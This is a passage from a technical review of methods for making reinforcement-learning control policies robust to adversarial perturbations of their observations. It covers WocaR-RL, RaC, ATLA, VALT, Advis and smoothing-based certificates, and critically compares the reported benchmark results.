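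RADIAL still considers one step at a time. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. A penalty may keep the agent's actions almost constant on both routes, but next to the bomb even a tiny deviation is enough to reach it. The agent needs to choose the other route, which requires an estimate of each action's worst-case return.

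WocaR-RL, the method of Liang and colleagues, gets this estimate without training an adversary. It uses the fact that an adversary who changes only observations can affect the episode only through the policy's actions. Let A(s′) be the set of actions that the policy would take at some allowed perturbation of s′. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, an additional critic learns the target

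r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′)

Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's worst-case values are 50 for braking and 10 for coasting. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 if the adversary can induce either action, but 50.5 if it can induce only braking. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this calculation with the exact sets of actions the adversary can induce converges to the true worst-case values. Convex relaxation may give too large a set, which makes the estimate pessimistic. The method needs no extra simulation because the critic learns from the policy's recorded steps.

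WocaR-RL then adds two terms to the loss. The first favours actions with a high worst-case value. The second is an SA penalty, weighted at each state by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values, so that it counts more when the choice of action matters. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle. The two terms support each other, because a policy with stable actions has smaller sets A(s′) and so better worst-case values.

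Liang and colleagues tested the Atari policies with PA-AD, the learned adversary described in the previous section, at a budget of 3/255. On BankHeist, WocaR-RL scored 754, RADIAL 508 and SA-DQN 489. On Pong, WocaR-RL scored 19.7, RADIAL 13.2 and SA-DQN 18.7, so RADIAL did not keep the lead over SA-DQN that it had under the gradient attack. WocaR-RL took about 18 hours to train, roughly as long as RADIAL.

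### Robustness as a constraint

All these methods depend on a weight that the developer fixes before training, usually after trying several values. Andam and colleagues adjust the weight during training instead. They maximise the clean return subject to a limit on the loss under attack:

clean return − worst-case return ≤ Δ, with Δ = η × |current clean return|

In this formula, η is the tolerated fraction, so η = 0.2 accepts a loss of 20%. The true loss is unknown during training, so an upper bound C takes its place. After each batch of episodes, the weight λ changes according to

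λ ← max{0, λ + ν(C − Δ)}

where ν is a small step size. The weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and falls once it does not. An ordinary penalty is the special case in which λ never changes. Andam and colleagues call the approach Robustness as a Constraint, or RaC.

RaC-SA uses the corrected SA bound for C. RaC-Radial uses a new bound with two terms. The first is essentially the RADIAL loss. It is the average harm of the actions an adversary would induce, measured by their advantage at the states the policy visits without an attack. A policy under attack soon reaches other states, and the second term, a multiple of the average total-variation distance, covers the additional loss this may cause. This is a good reason to combine RADIAL with an SA penalty.

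Andam and colleagues justify combining WocaR-RL with an SA penalty by a similar bound, but it is equivalent to the SA bound. Its first term is minus the loss, so the inequality has the form x ≤ −x + 2y, which simplifies to x ≤ y. The effect of stable actions on the sets A(s′) is a better reason to combine them. A third variant, RaC-Mono, uses worst-case values like those in WocaR-RL and requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

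RaC-SA aims for the tolerance η but does not guarantee it, because the training program estimates the largest reward from recent episodes and leaves out the terms for how much the policy changes between updates. C is also as loose as the bounds it is derived from. With the constant of 20,000 from above and a clean return of 50, a tolerance of 20% is 10, which RaC-SA can meet only if the average total-variation distance is below 0.0005. If the policy never gets below that distance, λ rises to its upper limit and stays there. Andam and colleagues chose this limit by trying values from 0.05 to 1, so the method would then again amount to a fixed weight found by search.

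### The 2026 retest

Andam and colleagues trained eight versions of these methods with PPO and attacked each with the 2,328 adversaries described in the previous section. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return across the three families of attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty alone | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
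| WocaR-RL alone | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

With the SA penalty alone, the retested Walker2d policy had a return of only 401 under attack, compared with 2,468 for the 2020 policy at the same budget of 0.05. Stronger attacks probably explain part of the drop, but the policies also differ. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 1.0, while Andam and colleagues stopped at 0.1. If the two programs scale the penalty in the same way, the retest left out the heaviest penalties. Shortlisting by clean return may also have discarded robust policies that had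 a heavy penalty and a modest clean return. The SA policy that Andam and colleagues report for Walker2d has one of the highest clean returns in the table and one of the lowest returns under attack.

WocaR-RL alone scored −89 on HalfCheetah, but this version contains only the term for worst-case values. The method that Liang and colleagues published also includes a weighted SA penalty, so the WocaR-RL + SA row is a fairer guide to it. When they tested their method without the penalty on Hopper, it still did better than methods that train against a learned adversary. The retest, however, gives much less reason to rely on the worst-case term alone.

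The gains from combining methods are too large for these reservations to explain. Adding the SA penalty raised RADIAL's attacked return on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977 and WocaR-RL's from 185 to 4,444, under the same selection rule and with the same kinds of adversaries. The penalty improved both methods on all three robots, though only modestly on Hopper.

The case for a learned weight is less clear. A RaC method had the highest return under attack on every robot, but the best RaC method varied between robots. On Hopper, RaC-SA had a slightly lower return under attack than the plain SA penalty and a much lower clean return. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial beat WocaR-RL + SA by only 200 points. With three training seeds and one selected policy per cell, a difference of that size could easily disappear if the experiment were repeated.

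The developer also still has to choose the tolerance η. Under the RS attack on HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial had a return of 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%, so a stricter limit did not produce a more robust policy. The finished policies also exceeded their tolerances. The RaC-Radial policy for Hopper, trained with a tolerance of 20%, lost 43% of its return under the worst attack. The constraint applies to discounted returns and these figures are undiscounted, but the gap is too wide to treat η as a guarantee of performance.

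### The cost in clean return

The penalty's effect on clean return depends on the task. It raised clean return on Humanoid and lowered it on Freeway. On HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues measured clean returns of 5,566 for undefended PPO, 4,724 for RADIAL and 4,175 for SA-PPO. Under the MAD attack at half the perturbation budget used in training, the undefended policy still had the highest return, at 5,179. At the full budget its return fell to 1,484, while both defended policies stayed above 4,000. A developer who expected only small errors on HalfCheetah would therefore have got a higher return without either defense.

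Some of the apparent drop in clean scores may reflect reduced overfitting. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained policies on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and tested them on both the 200 training levels and new ones. In the game CoinRun, RADIAL lowered the clean score on the training levels from 8.3 to 7.1 but left the score on new levels at 6.7. In Jumper, it lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels and from 4.2 to 3.9 on new ones.

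The 2026 table includes no undefended policy, but it does allow comparison between defences. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial's clean return was about 9% lower than the SA policy's, but its return under attack was more than eleven times as high. The trade-off was worse on Hopper, where the most robust policy's clean return was 26% lower than the SA policy's and its return under attack was only 358 points higher.

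In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict is mostly avoidable. If the best action at the true state is also the best action at every observation the adversary may show, a policy that is optimal without attacks is also optimal under attack, because it takes the right action whichever observation it receives. Li and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of actions, this condition can fail only near states where two actions tie for best or where the optimal values jump. They consider such states negligible in complex tasks.

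That last step is doubtful. In the braking example from the first section, the condition fails between 18 m and 22 m. A car closing in on the vehicle ahead has to pass through this range, even though it may be a small part of all possible distances. The argument also applies poorly to continuous actions. If a robot's ideal torque varies smoothly with its joint angles, almost no two neighbouring states have exactly the same best action.

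Li and colleagues also explain why ordinary training produces fragile policies even where a robust optimum exists. A DQN learns by reducing its average Bellman error, the difference between its estimate for an action and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This average can be small even when the errors at isolated points are large. For example, suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the network prefers the wrong action in a sliver of width 0.0001 every 0.01. Only 1% of states are affected, so the clean return may barely fall, but an adversary with a budget of 0.005 can shift any observation into a sliver. They therefore propose minimising the largest error instead of the average, using a computable approximation, and call the resulting methods CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO.

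*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the conference paper that introduced CAR-DQN, compared it with the earlier methods on four Atari games. CAR-DQN scored clearly higher on RoadRunner, both with and without attacks, and about the same as the others on the remaining three games. Without attacks, the scores of SA-DQN and WocaR-RL on BankHeist, and of RADIAL on RoadRunner, tended to fall during training, which the paper attributes to penalties that conflict with the ordinary loss. CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, compared with 12 for RADIAL, 20 for WocaR-RL and 27 for SA-DQN.

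CAR-DQN scored almost the same with and without an attack throughout training, which Li and colleagues take as support for their theory. However, the attack was a ten-step gradient search, and other policies have withstood that attack but failed against a stronger one. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, SA-DQN scored 1,245 on BankHeist without an attack and 1,176 under the gradient search, but only 489 under the stronger PA-AD attack.

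## Training against an adversary

Adversarial training perturbs the observations during training episodes, so the policy has to earn its reward despite the errors. With a training penalty, by contrast, the policy learns from episodes with true observations. The simplest version of adversarial training failed badly, and later methods differ in how they choose the perturbations and how much extra simulation they need.

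### Perturbing a share of the steps

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies while a gradient attack perturbed the observations in either half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, perturbing half of the steps lowered the clean return from 3,168 to 174 and the return under attack from 734 to 42. Perturbing all of them lowered the clean return to 6. The policies for Walker2d and Humanoid failed too. DQN policies still learned to play Atari games but gained no protection. On BankHeist, the clean score fell from 1,308 to 1,126 and the score under attack from 56 to 9.

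The choice of attack may explain part of this failure. The attack always gave the policy the allowed observation that PPO's critic rated lowest. For the braking car with a budget of 2 m, that is a reading 2 m too short. A policy trained only on such readings would learn to brake when the reading drops below 18 m, because the true distance is then 20 m. With correct readings, it would brake 2 m too late.

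In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against a critic-based attack, but the clean return on Hopper was 2,755, so this kind of training does not always make clean return collapse. The Hopper policy did better than undefended PPO under the RS attack (1,219 compared with 794) but worse under the stronger, learned SA-RL adversary (291 compared with 636), so training against one attack did not protect it from a stronger one.

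A more basic difficulty is that the effects of perturbations compound. Suppose perturbed observations give a walking robot a 1% chance of falling at each step. It then stays upright for 100 steps in 37% of episodes and for 500 steps in fewer than 1%. The training data therefore come mostly from the start of each episode and include little steady walking.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge to show how an adversary can be too strong for training to work. An agent can recover from large errors on open ground, but on the bridge the same errors can make crossing impossible however long the agent trains. If another route exists, the agent should learn to take it. If the bridge is the only route, every episode fails and no action earns more reward than any other, so the policy has nothing to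 learn from. Weaker perturbations avoid this problem, but if they are too weak the policy does not become robust.

### Alternating training with a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradient attack with an SA-RL adversary that learns alongside the policy. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the policy and run episodes in which the adversary observes the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the perturbation budget and shows the result to the policy.
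2. Update the adversary with PPO to lower the policy's return.
3. Freeze the adversary and run new episodes with it still perturbing the observations.
4. Update the policy with PPO on these episodes, using the observations it received instead of the true states.

Each round updates each network once, so the adversary never reaches its optimum against the current policy. It only needs to adapt as the policy changes. Policies trained on the true states did worse than those trained on the perturbed states.

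The alternation prevents the policy from relying on a correction that works against only one adversary. If a frozen adversary always adds 2 m to the car's distance readings, the policy can learn to subtract 2 m. The next adversary can exploit this by subtracting 2 m itself, which makes the car brake unnecessarily.

### Why memory helps

Training the policy is harder than training the adversary, because only the adversary observes the true state. While the adversary is frozen, each true state produces each observation with a fixed probability, so training the policy means solving a partially observable MDP. The best policy for a partially observable MDP generally depends on past observations as well as the current one.

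In the braking car example, remembering an earlier reading can narrow the range of possible distances. With a reading of 21 m and a budget of 2 m, the true distance is between 19 m and 23 m. The previous reading was 20.5 m, so the distance was then between 18.5 m and 22.5 m. If the gap closes by 1.5 m per step, it is now between 17 m and 21 m. Only distances from 19 m to 21 m fit both readings, so memory halves the uncertainty. But if the previous reading had also been 2 m too long, at 22.5 m, it would have put the current distance between 19 m and 23 m, and memory would not have narrowed the range.

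Zhang and colleagues first tested this on their small grid with traps. A solver for partially observable MDPs found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the maximum reward despite the adversary. Such solvers cannot handle simulated robots, so for those the researchers used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information about past observations and actions from step to step. It had one layer of 64 units, and training accounted for the effect of observations up to 100 steps back. When they used SA-RL to attack an LSTM policy, the adversary also had an LSTM.

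The table gives the clean return and then the lowest return under six kinds of attack. Each cell describes the median policy of 21 training runs.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO + LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
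| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA + LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA + LSTM + SA penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone gave little protection, and on HalfCheetah the return under attack was lower with it. Adding memory to ATLA raised the return under attack on all four robots, by 248 to 1,006 points. Memory does little on its own because ordinary training does not reward a policy for using it to check observations.

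The case for a learned adversary without memory is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that this version outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but the returns they report under attack are lower than SA-PPO's on all four robots. It did worst on Ant, where the adversary must choose a change for each of the 111 numbers in the observation. Adding the SA penalty to ATLA with memory raised the return under attack on Ant from 716 to 3,765 but made almost no difference on Walker2d.

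The combination had the highest return under attack on every robot, which fits the idea that the network and the strategy need separate protection. On Hopper, raising the weight of the SA penalty did not bring SA-PPO up to ATLA's level, and at the largest weight SA-PPO's clean return fell to 1,436. But the experiment did not include an LSTM policy with the penalty and no adversary, so it is unclear how much of the combination's lead over SA-PPO comes from the adversary. ATLA also trained for 5 million steps on three of the robots, versus 2 million for SA-PPO.

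### Reusing recorded steps

ATLA relies on fresh episodes because the adversary has to learn the weaknesses of the current policy, and data from older policies can mislead it. This is a disadvantage because off-policy algorithms need much less simulation by storing past steps and learning from them many times. Soft actor-critic (SAC), one such algorithm, also rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random.

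*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (June 2025) introduced a way to do without the adversary's episodes. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's, so its values must be the negative of the policy's values too. If Q(s, a) is the policy's expected return from taking action a in the true state s, with the adversary active afterwards, then the value to the adversary of showing ŝ is

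Q_adv(s, ŝ) = −Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

Suppose the policy's critic gives a Q-value of 50 for braking and 10 for coasting. An observation that makes the policy brake with probability 0.9 is worth −46 to the adversary, and one that makes it brake with probability 0.3 is worth −22. The adversary therefore prefers the second observation, and the training program can calculate this from the critic alone. The critic learns from recorded steps, with targets that assume the next observation is perturbed. WocaR-RL learns worst-case values in a similar way, but here the policy also trains on the perturbed observations.

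The method, called VALT, softens the adversary so that it does not always choose the worst observation. In VALT-SOFT, the probability of showing ŝ is proportional to exp(−V/τ), where V is the policy's value when it receives ŝ and τ controls the softness. With τ = 10, the adversary in the example shows the more harmful observation about 11 times as often as the other. In VALT-EPS, the adversary has a fixed probability of showing the worst observation that a gradient search finds, and otherwise shows a random allowed one. For both versions, the paper proves that repeated updates of a fixed policy's values converge.

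Experiments on four robots compared VALT with PPO and SAC policies. The table again gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack, for the median training seed.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with PPO | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC + SA penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
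| SAC with a PPO adversary | 7,487 / 1,823 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 6,351 / −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

VALT needed 0.5 million simulated steps on Hopper, 1 million on HalfCheetah, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant. ATLA with PPO used 10 million on the first three and 20 million on Ant. Much of this reduction comes from using SAC, since undefended SAC needs the same number of steps as VALT.

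SAC also explains some of the robustness. On Hopper, an undefended SAC policy kept 2,979 of its 3,199 points under attack, which left VALT little to improve. On Walker2d, the SA penalty alone did slightly better than VALT-SOFT. The clearest gains were on HalfCheetah and Ant, where VALT also used the penalty. A PPO policy with the penalty still did better on Ant, scoring 3,196 under attack, though it needed 10 million steps.

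Ordinary alternation, with a SAC policy and a PPO adversary, used 5 to 10 million more steps than VALT but did worse under attack on every robot except Hopper, where it came within 14 points of VALT-EPS. The paper suggests that alternation works only if the two learners stay in a narrow balance, and that softening the adversary allows more leeway. On Ant, however, VALT-SOFT became so pessimistic that training broke down when every recorded step came from a perturbed episode. An even mix of perturbed and clean data generally worked better. The lowest returns of both VALT policies on Ant came from a gradient attack on their own critics, which are trained to predict worst-case returns and are therefore useful to an attacker who obtains them.

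### Keeping the task solvable

The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues (January 2026) address the lost learning signal by adjusting the size of the perturbation to the situation, so it can be large on open ground and small on the bridge.

For each state and action, let Q_clean be the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst the best achievable return under the worst allowed attack. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if a policy adapted to it can still achieve

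Q ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

Suppose a short route over a bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, while a longer route is worth 90 and 50. With α = 0.6, the guaranteed values are 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 for the bridge and 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 74 for the longer route. A policy trained against attacks at this limit would take the longer route. With α = 0.8, the values are 84 and 82, so it would take the bridge. The developer's choice of α therefore sets how much clean return the policy gives up for safety.

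This only works if the budget is sensible. If the worst allowed attack destroys all reward everywhere, Q_worst is the same for every action. The guaranteed values then rank the actions exactly as the clean values do, so training does not favor a safer route.

The best achievable returns are unknown during training, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the policy as a stand-in and train an additional critic to predict its return for each perturbation size. A gradient attack sets the perturbation's direction. The program then tests 40 sizes, finds the largest that satisfies the inequality, and draws the actual size at random so that it exceeds this limit only 1% of the time.

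All tests used HalfCheetah. A SAC policy trained for 20 million steps without attacks and then for 30 million with them, using three random seeds per setting. Policies trained at one fixed perturbation size did well near that size and poorly elsewhere. Policies trained on sizes drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range. The best reward-preserving version, with α = 0.6, had a higher return than the policies trained on random sizes, both without attacks and at every perturbation size in the main comparison. Under other gradient attacks and random noise, policies trained at one fixed size sometimes did slightly better at that size.

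These results show that adapting the size helps against the kind of attack used in training. The tests did not include RS, SA-RL or PA-AD, and judging by earlier defences, returns would probably be lower under those attacks. The 50 million steps are also 50 times as many as VALT used on the same robot.

### Estimating attacked returns from clean episodes

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use importance sampling to estimate the return under attack without running any attacked episodes. This method uses episodes from one policy to estimate the return of another, giving more weight to actions the other policy would take more often.

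Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1. Braking leads to a return of 10 and coasting to a return of 0, so the expected return is 9. If an adversary can lower the probability of braking to 0.7, each braking episode gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 and each coasting episode a weight of 0.3/0.1. The estimated return under attack is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) × 10 + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) × 0 = 7.

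The method, Advis, takes the worst-case probabilities from output bounds, as RADIAL does. It then multiplies the weights over successive steps, so the estimate includes errors that build on each other, which RADIAL leaves out. The training loss either rewards a high estimate or penalises its distance from the clean return. The better loss differed between robots.

Multiplying weights over many steps makes the estimate erratic. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if it is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000. Andam and colleagues reduce the problem by raising the budget gradually over the first three quarters of training, normalising the weights and using short windows instead of whole episodes. Short windows steady the estimate but limit how far ahead it can track an error's effects. The estimate also does not exactly describe a real adversary,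 because it assumes a separate worst case for each action, and a single perturbation may not be able to produce them all.

Andam and colleagues tested Advis and two versions of ATLA against the 2,328 adversaries from the previous section. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA trains the policy against PA-AD instead of SA-RL. None of the policies had memory, and none combined two defences. Training time is a multiple of the time for undefended PPO on HalfCheetah.

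| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots, ahead of RADIAL and the worst-case term of WocaR-RL. But combinations of penalties did better than Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d in the group's other 2026 study, which reports identical figures for the shared baselines. Nobody has yet published a test of Advis combined with an SA penalty. On Walker2d, the policy with the SA penalty also had a higher return than Advis when returns were averaged over more than the strongest 2% of adversaries.

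ATLA did much worse here than in 2021. The results do not contradict each other, because this time it had no memory and trained for 2 million steps instead of 5 million. But they suggest that the learned adversary contributes less than the method's name implies. PA-ATLA's results on Walker2d show one reason. The policy scored 3,737 under PA-AD, the kind of adversary it had trained against, but only 1,624 under RS. The training settings that produced the strongest PA-AD adversaries also mostly differed from one defence to another. A policy that learns to withstand one adversary may therefore still fail against another of the same type.

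### Costs compared with training penalties

An adversary that learns from its own episodes roughly doubles the simulation needed, whereas penalties, VALT and Advis need no extra episodes. On HalfCheetah, the extra episodes made little difference to ATLA's training time compared with penalties, because simulation is fast and a penalty requires its own search or bound at every update. The difference would be much larger with a slow simulator or a real robot, and the robot would also have to run episodes designed to make it fail.

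Adversarial training is also less steady. Zhang and colleagues measured the return of the 2021 combination of ATLA, memory and the SA penalty on Hopper at five points during training. The clean return fell from 3,440 to 1,161 between 20% and 40% of the way through, then recovered. The return under RS fell from 3,181 at 80% to 2,244 at the end. They still report that training reliably converged. Andam and colleagues, however, found that ATLA needed a gradually rising budget to converge. Their version trains the policy on weak perturbations first, but always trains the adversary at full strength.

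A coding error may have affected some of the older results. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-PPO code added far too little random noise in its Langevin search, and that the error carried over to later programs, including the one for ATLA. As a result, early in training the search hardly moved away from the true observation, and the penalty had little effect. The published figures for ATLA with the SA penalty may therefore understate how well the combination can perform.

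The loss of clean return varies too much between experiments to favour either approach. On HalfCheetah in 2021, the SA penalty alone reduced the clean return from 7,117 to 3,632, while ATLA with memory and the penalty kept 6,157 and was more robust. In the 2026 tests, ATLA alone had a higher clean return than the SA penalty on HalfCheetah, but it lost 94% of that return under attack. On Hopper, by contrast, Advis had a clean return 27% lower than the SA penalty's, but its return under attack was 39% higher.

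## Guarantees from smoothing and output bounds

A certificate covers every perturbation within the budget, including untested ones. An action certificate guarantees that the policy takes the same action at every allowed observation. An output interval guarantees that a continuous action, such as a torque, stays between two limits. Only a return certificate concerns performance directly, guaranteeing that an episode's return, or the chance of reaching a given return, stays above some value.

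### Bounds on the network's output

Some training penalties use convex relaxation to compute bounds on the network's outputs across all allowed observations. The same bounds can certify that no allowed perturbation changes the chosen action. Suppose a car's DQN estimates returns that are bounded between 4.6 and 5.3 for braking and between 2.5 and 3.9 for coasting. The lower bound for braking exceeds the upper bound for coasting, so no allowed perturbation can make the car coast. If the upper bound for coasting were 4.8, the ranges would overlap and the bounds could not certify braking. The car might still always brake, because the bounds can be loose and the two extremes might not occur for the same observation.

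The action certification rate is the share of actions in test episodes that such a calculation certifies. In the 2020 experiments with SA-DQN, where each pixel could change by up to one grey level, policies trained with convex relaxation had a rate of 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. Policies trained with a gradient search had a rate of zero on all four games. The one for Pong still got a perfect score under attack, so a low rate does not mean that a policy is fragile.

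If every action in an episode has a certificate, the return has one too, because the episode unfolds exactly as it would without an attack. At a certification rate of 98.4%, about 16 in every 1,000 actions lack a certificate. Changing one of them can lead to states that the test episodes never visited, and the other certificates then guarantee nothing about the return. For DDPG policies, convex relaxation bounds how far an attack can move the action. The SA penalty made this bound a few times smaller on all five tasks tested, but a bound on torque does not give a bound on return either. The SA-DQN paper said that certifying the return was then impossible for most tasks, because their dynamics and rewards are too complex.

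### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating the policy and its environment as a black box. They adapted randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. It adds so much random noise to the input that a small deliberate change can only slightly alter the probability of any outcome. The procedure has five steps:

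1. Choose a noise level σ and train the policy on observations with Gaussian noise of that standard deviation added to every number.
2. Keep adding fresh noise to each observation when the policy is in use.
3. Run many episodes with the noise but no adversary, and count how often the return reaches a target.
4. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability of reaching the target.
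5. Under any adversary with a total budget of B, the probability of reaching the target is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Suppose the policy reaches the target with probability 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the bound for B = 0.5σ is Φ(0.78), or about 0.78. It falls to about 0.61 for B = σ and 0.24 for B = 2σ.

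The budget B covers the whole episode. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the perturbations at each step, then

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. The adversary can spend everything on one crucial frame or spread it out. If it can instead use up to ε at every one of H steps, the total is B = ε√H. With ε = 0.05σ, an episode of 100 steps gives B = 0.5σ, one of 400 steps gives σ and one of 1,600 steps gives 2σ. The guaranteed probability in the example therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.61 and then to 0.24, even though the error at each step is no larger.

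Kumar and colleagues bound the mean return by applying the formula to every possible target. Suppose a player scores at least one goal with probability 0.9 and a second with probability 0.6. The mean is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 goals. With B = 0.5σ, the two probabilities are at least 0.78 and 0.40, so the mean is at least about 1.18. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, allowing for sampling error means lowering each estimated probability by about 1.4 percentage points before applying the formula.

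The certified mean for smoothed policies was higher than the mean that undefended policies achieved under attack, both on CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a one-round version of Pong. Attacks on the smoothed policies did far less damage than the certificates allowed for. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

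### Adversaries that react to earlier steps

The proof for image classifiers compares two bell curves of the same shape, one centred on the true image and one on the perturbed image. This comparison fails for an episode because the adversary can react during it. If the car in the braking example does not brake, an adversary who sees this can infer that the noise probably made the gap look larger. It can then save its budget for episodes where the noise has helped the car. Later perturbations then depend on earlier noise, so the sequence of perturbed observations no longer follows a shifted bell curve.

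Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula holds anyway. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random, then work backwards from the end of the episode. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the size of a perturbation matters, and the adversary can do equally well by moving its remaining budget to the step before. Repeating this argument puts the whole budget into a single number of the first observation, when the adversary has nothing yet to react to.

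The formula is also the best possible without further assumptions. For example, suppose the policy wins a one-step game if the first number it receives is below a threshold. An adversary that adds B to this number lowers the probability of winning to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

Attacks do less damage in most environments than in this game, but the certificate still assumes the worst case. It gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula allows for an early perturbation that ruins every later round, whereas each round of Pong depends only loosely on the one before. Attacking 25 rounds as strongly as one takes five times the total budget. Keeping the same guarantee against that budget would require five times the noise, which the policy cannot tolerate.

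### Certificates for single actions and whole episodes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing for both action and return certificates. For an action certificate, the program adds noise to many copies of the observation, averages each action's Q-value over the copies and takes the action with the highest average. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest possible Q-values, no perturbation shorter than

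r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can change the action. More noise raises σ but also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so the certified radius r is largest at some intermediate noise level.

The range of possible Q-values is unknown, so CROP estimates it from sampled states. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) show that the radius depends heavily on this range. With average Q-values of 3 and −3, a noise level of 0.1 and 100 samples, the radius is 0.086 if the range is −3.5 to 3.5 but 0.007 if it is −10 to 10. They warn that too narrow an estimate exaggerates the radius, but CROP clips Q-values to the estimated range, so the radius remains valid for the clipped policy. Sun, Gao and Weng's own method avoids the problem by counting how often the policy chooses each action across noisy copies of the observation. If it chooses braking for 90% of copies and coasting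 for 10%, the radius is 1.28σ, before any allowance for sampling error.

CROP certifies returns in three ways. One subtracts the largest possible loss from the mean return under noise:

mean − (highest return − lowest return) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ

For a game that pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with a 90% chance of winning and ε√H = σ, this bound gives 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while policy smoothing guarantees 0.61. Another method bounds a percentile of the return. With ε√H = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return under noise alone. The percentile bound uses the same formula as policy smoothing, so the proof by Kumar and colleagues extends it to adversaries that react.

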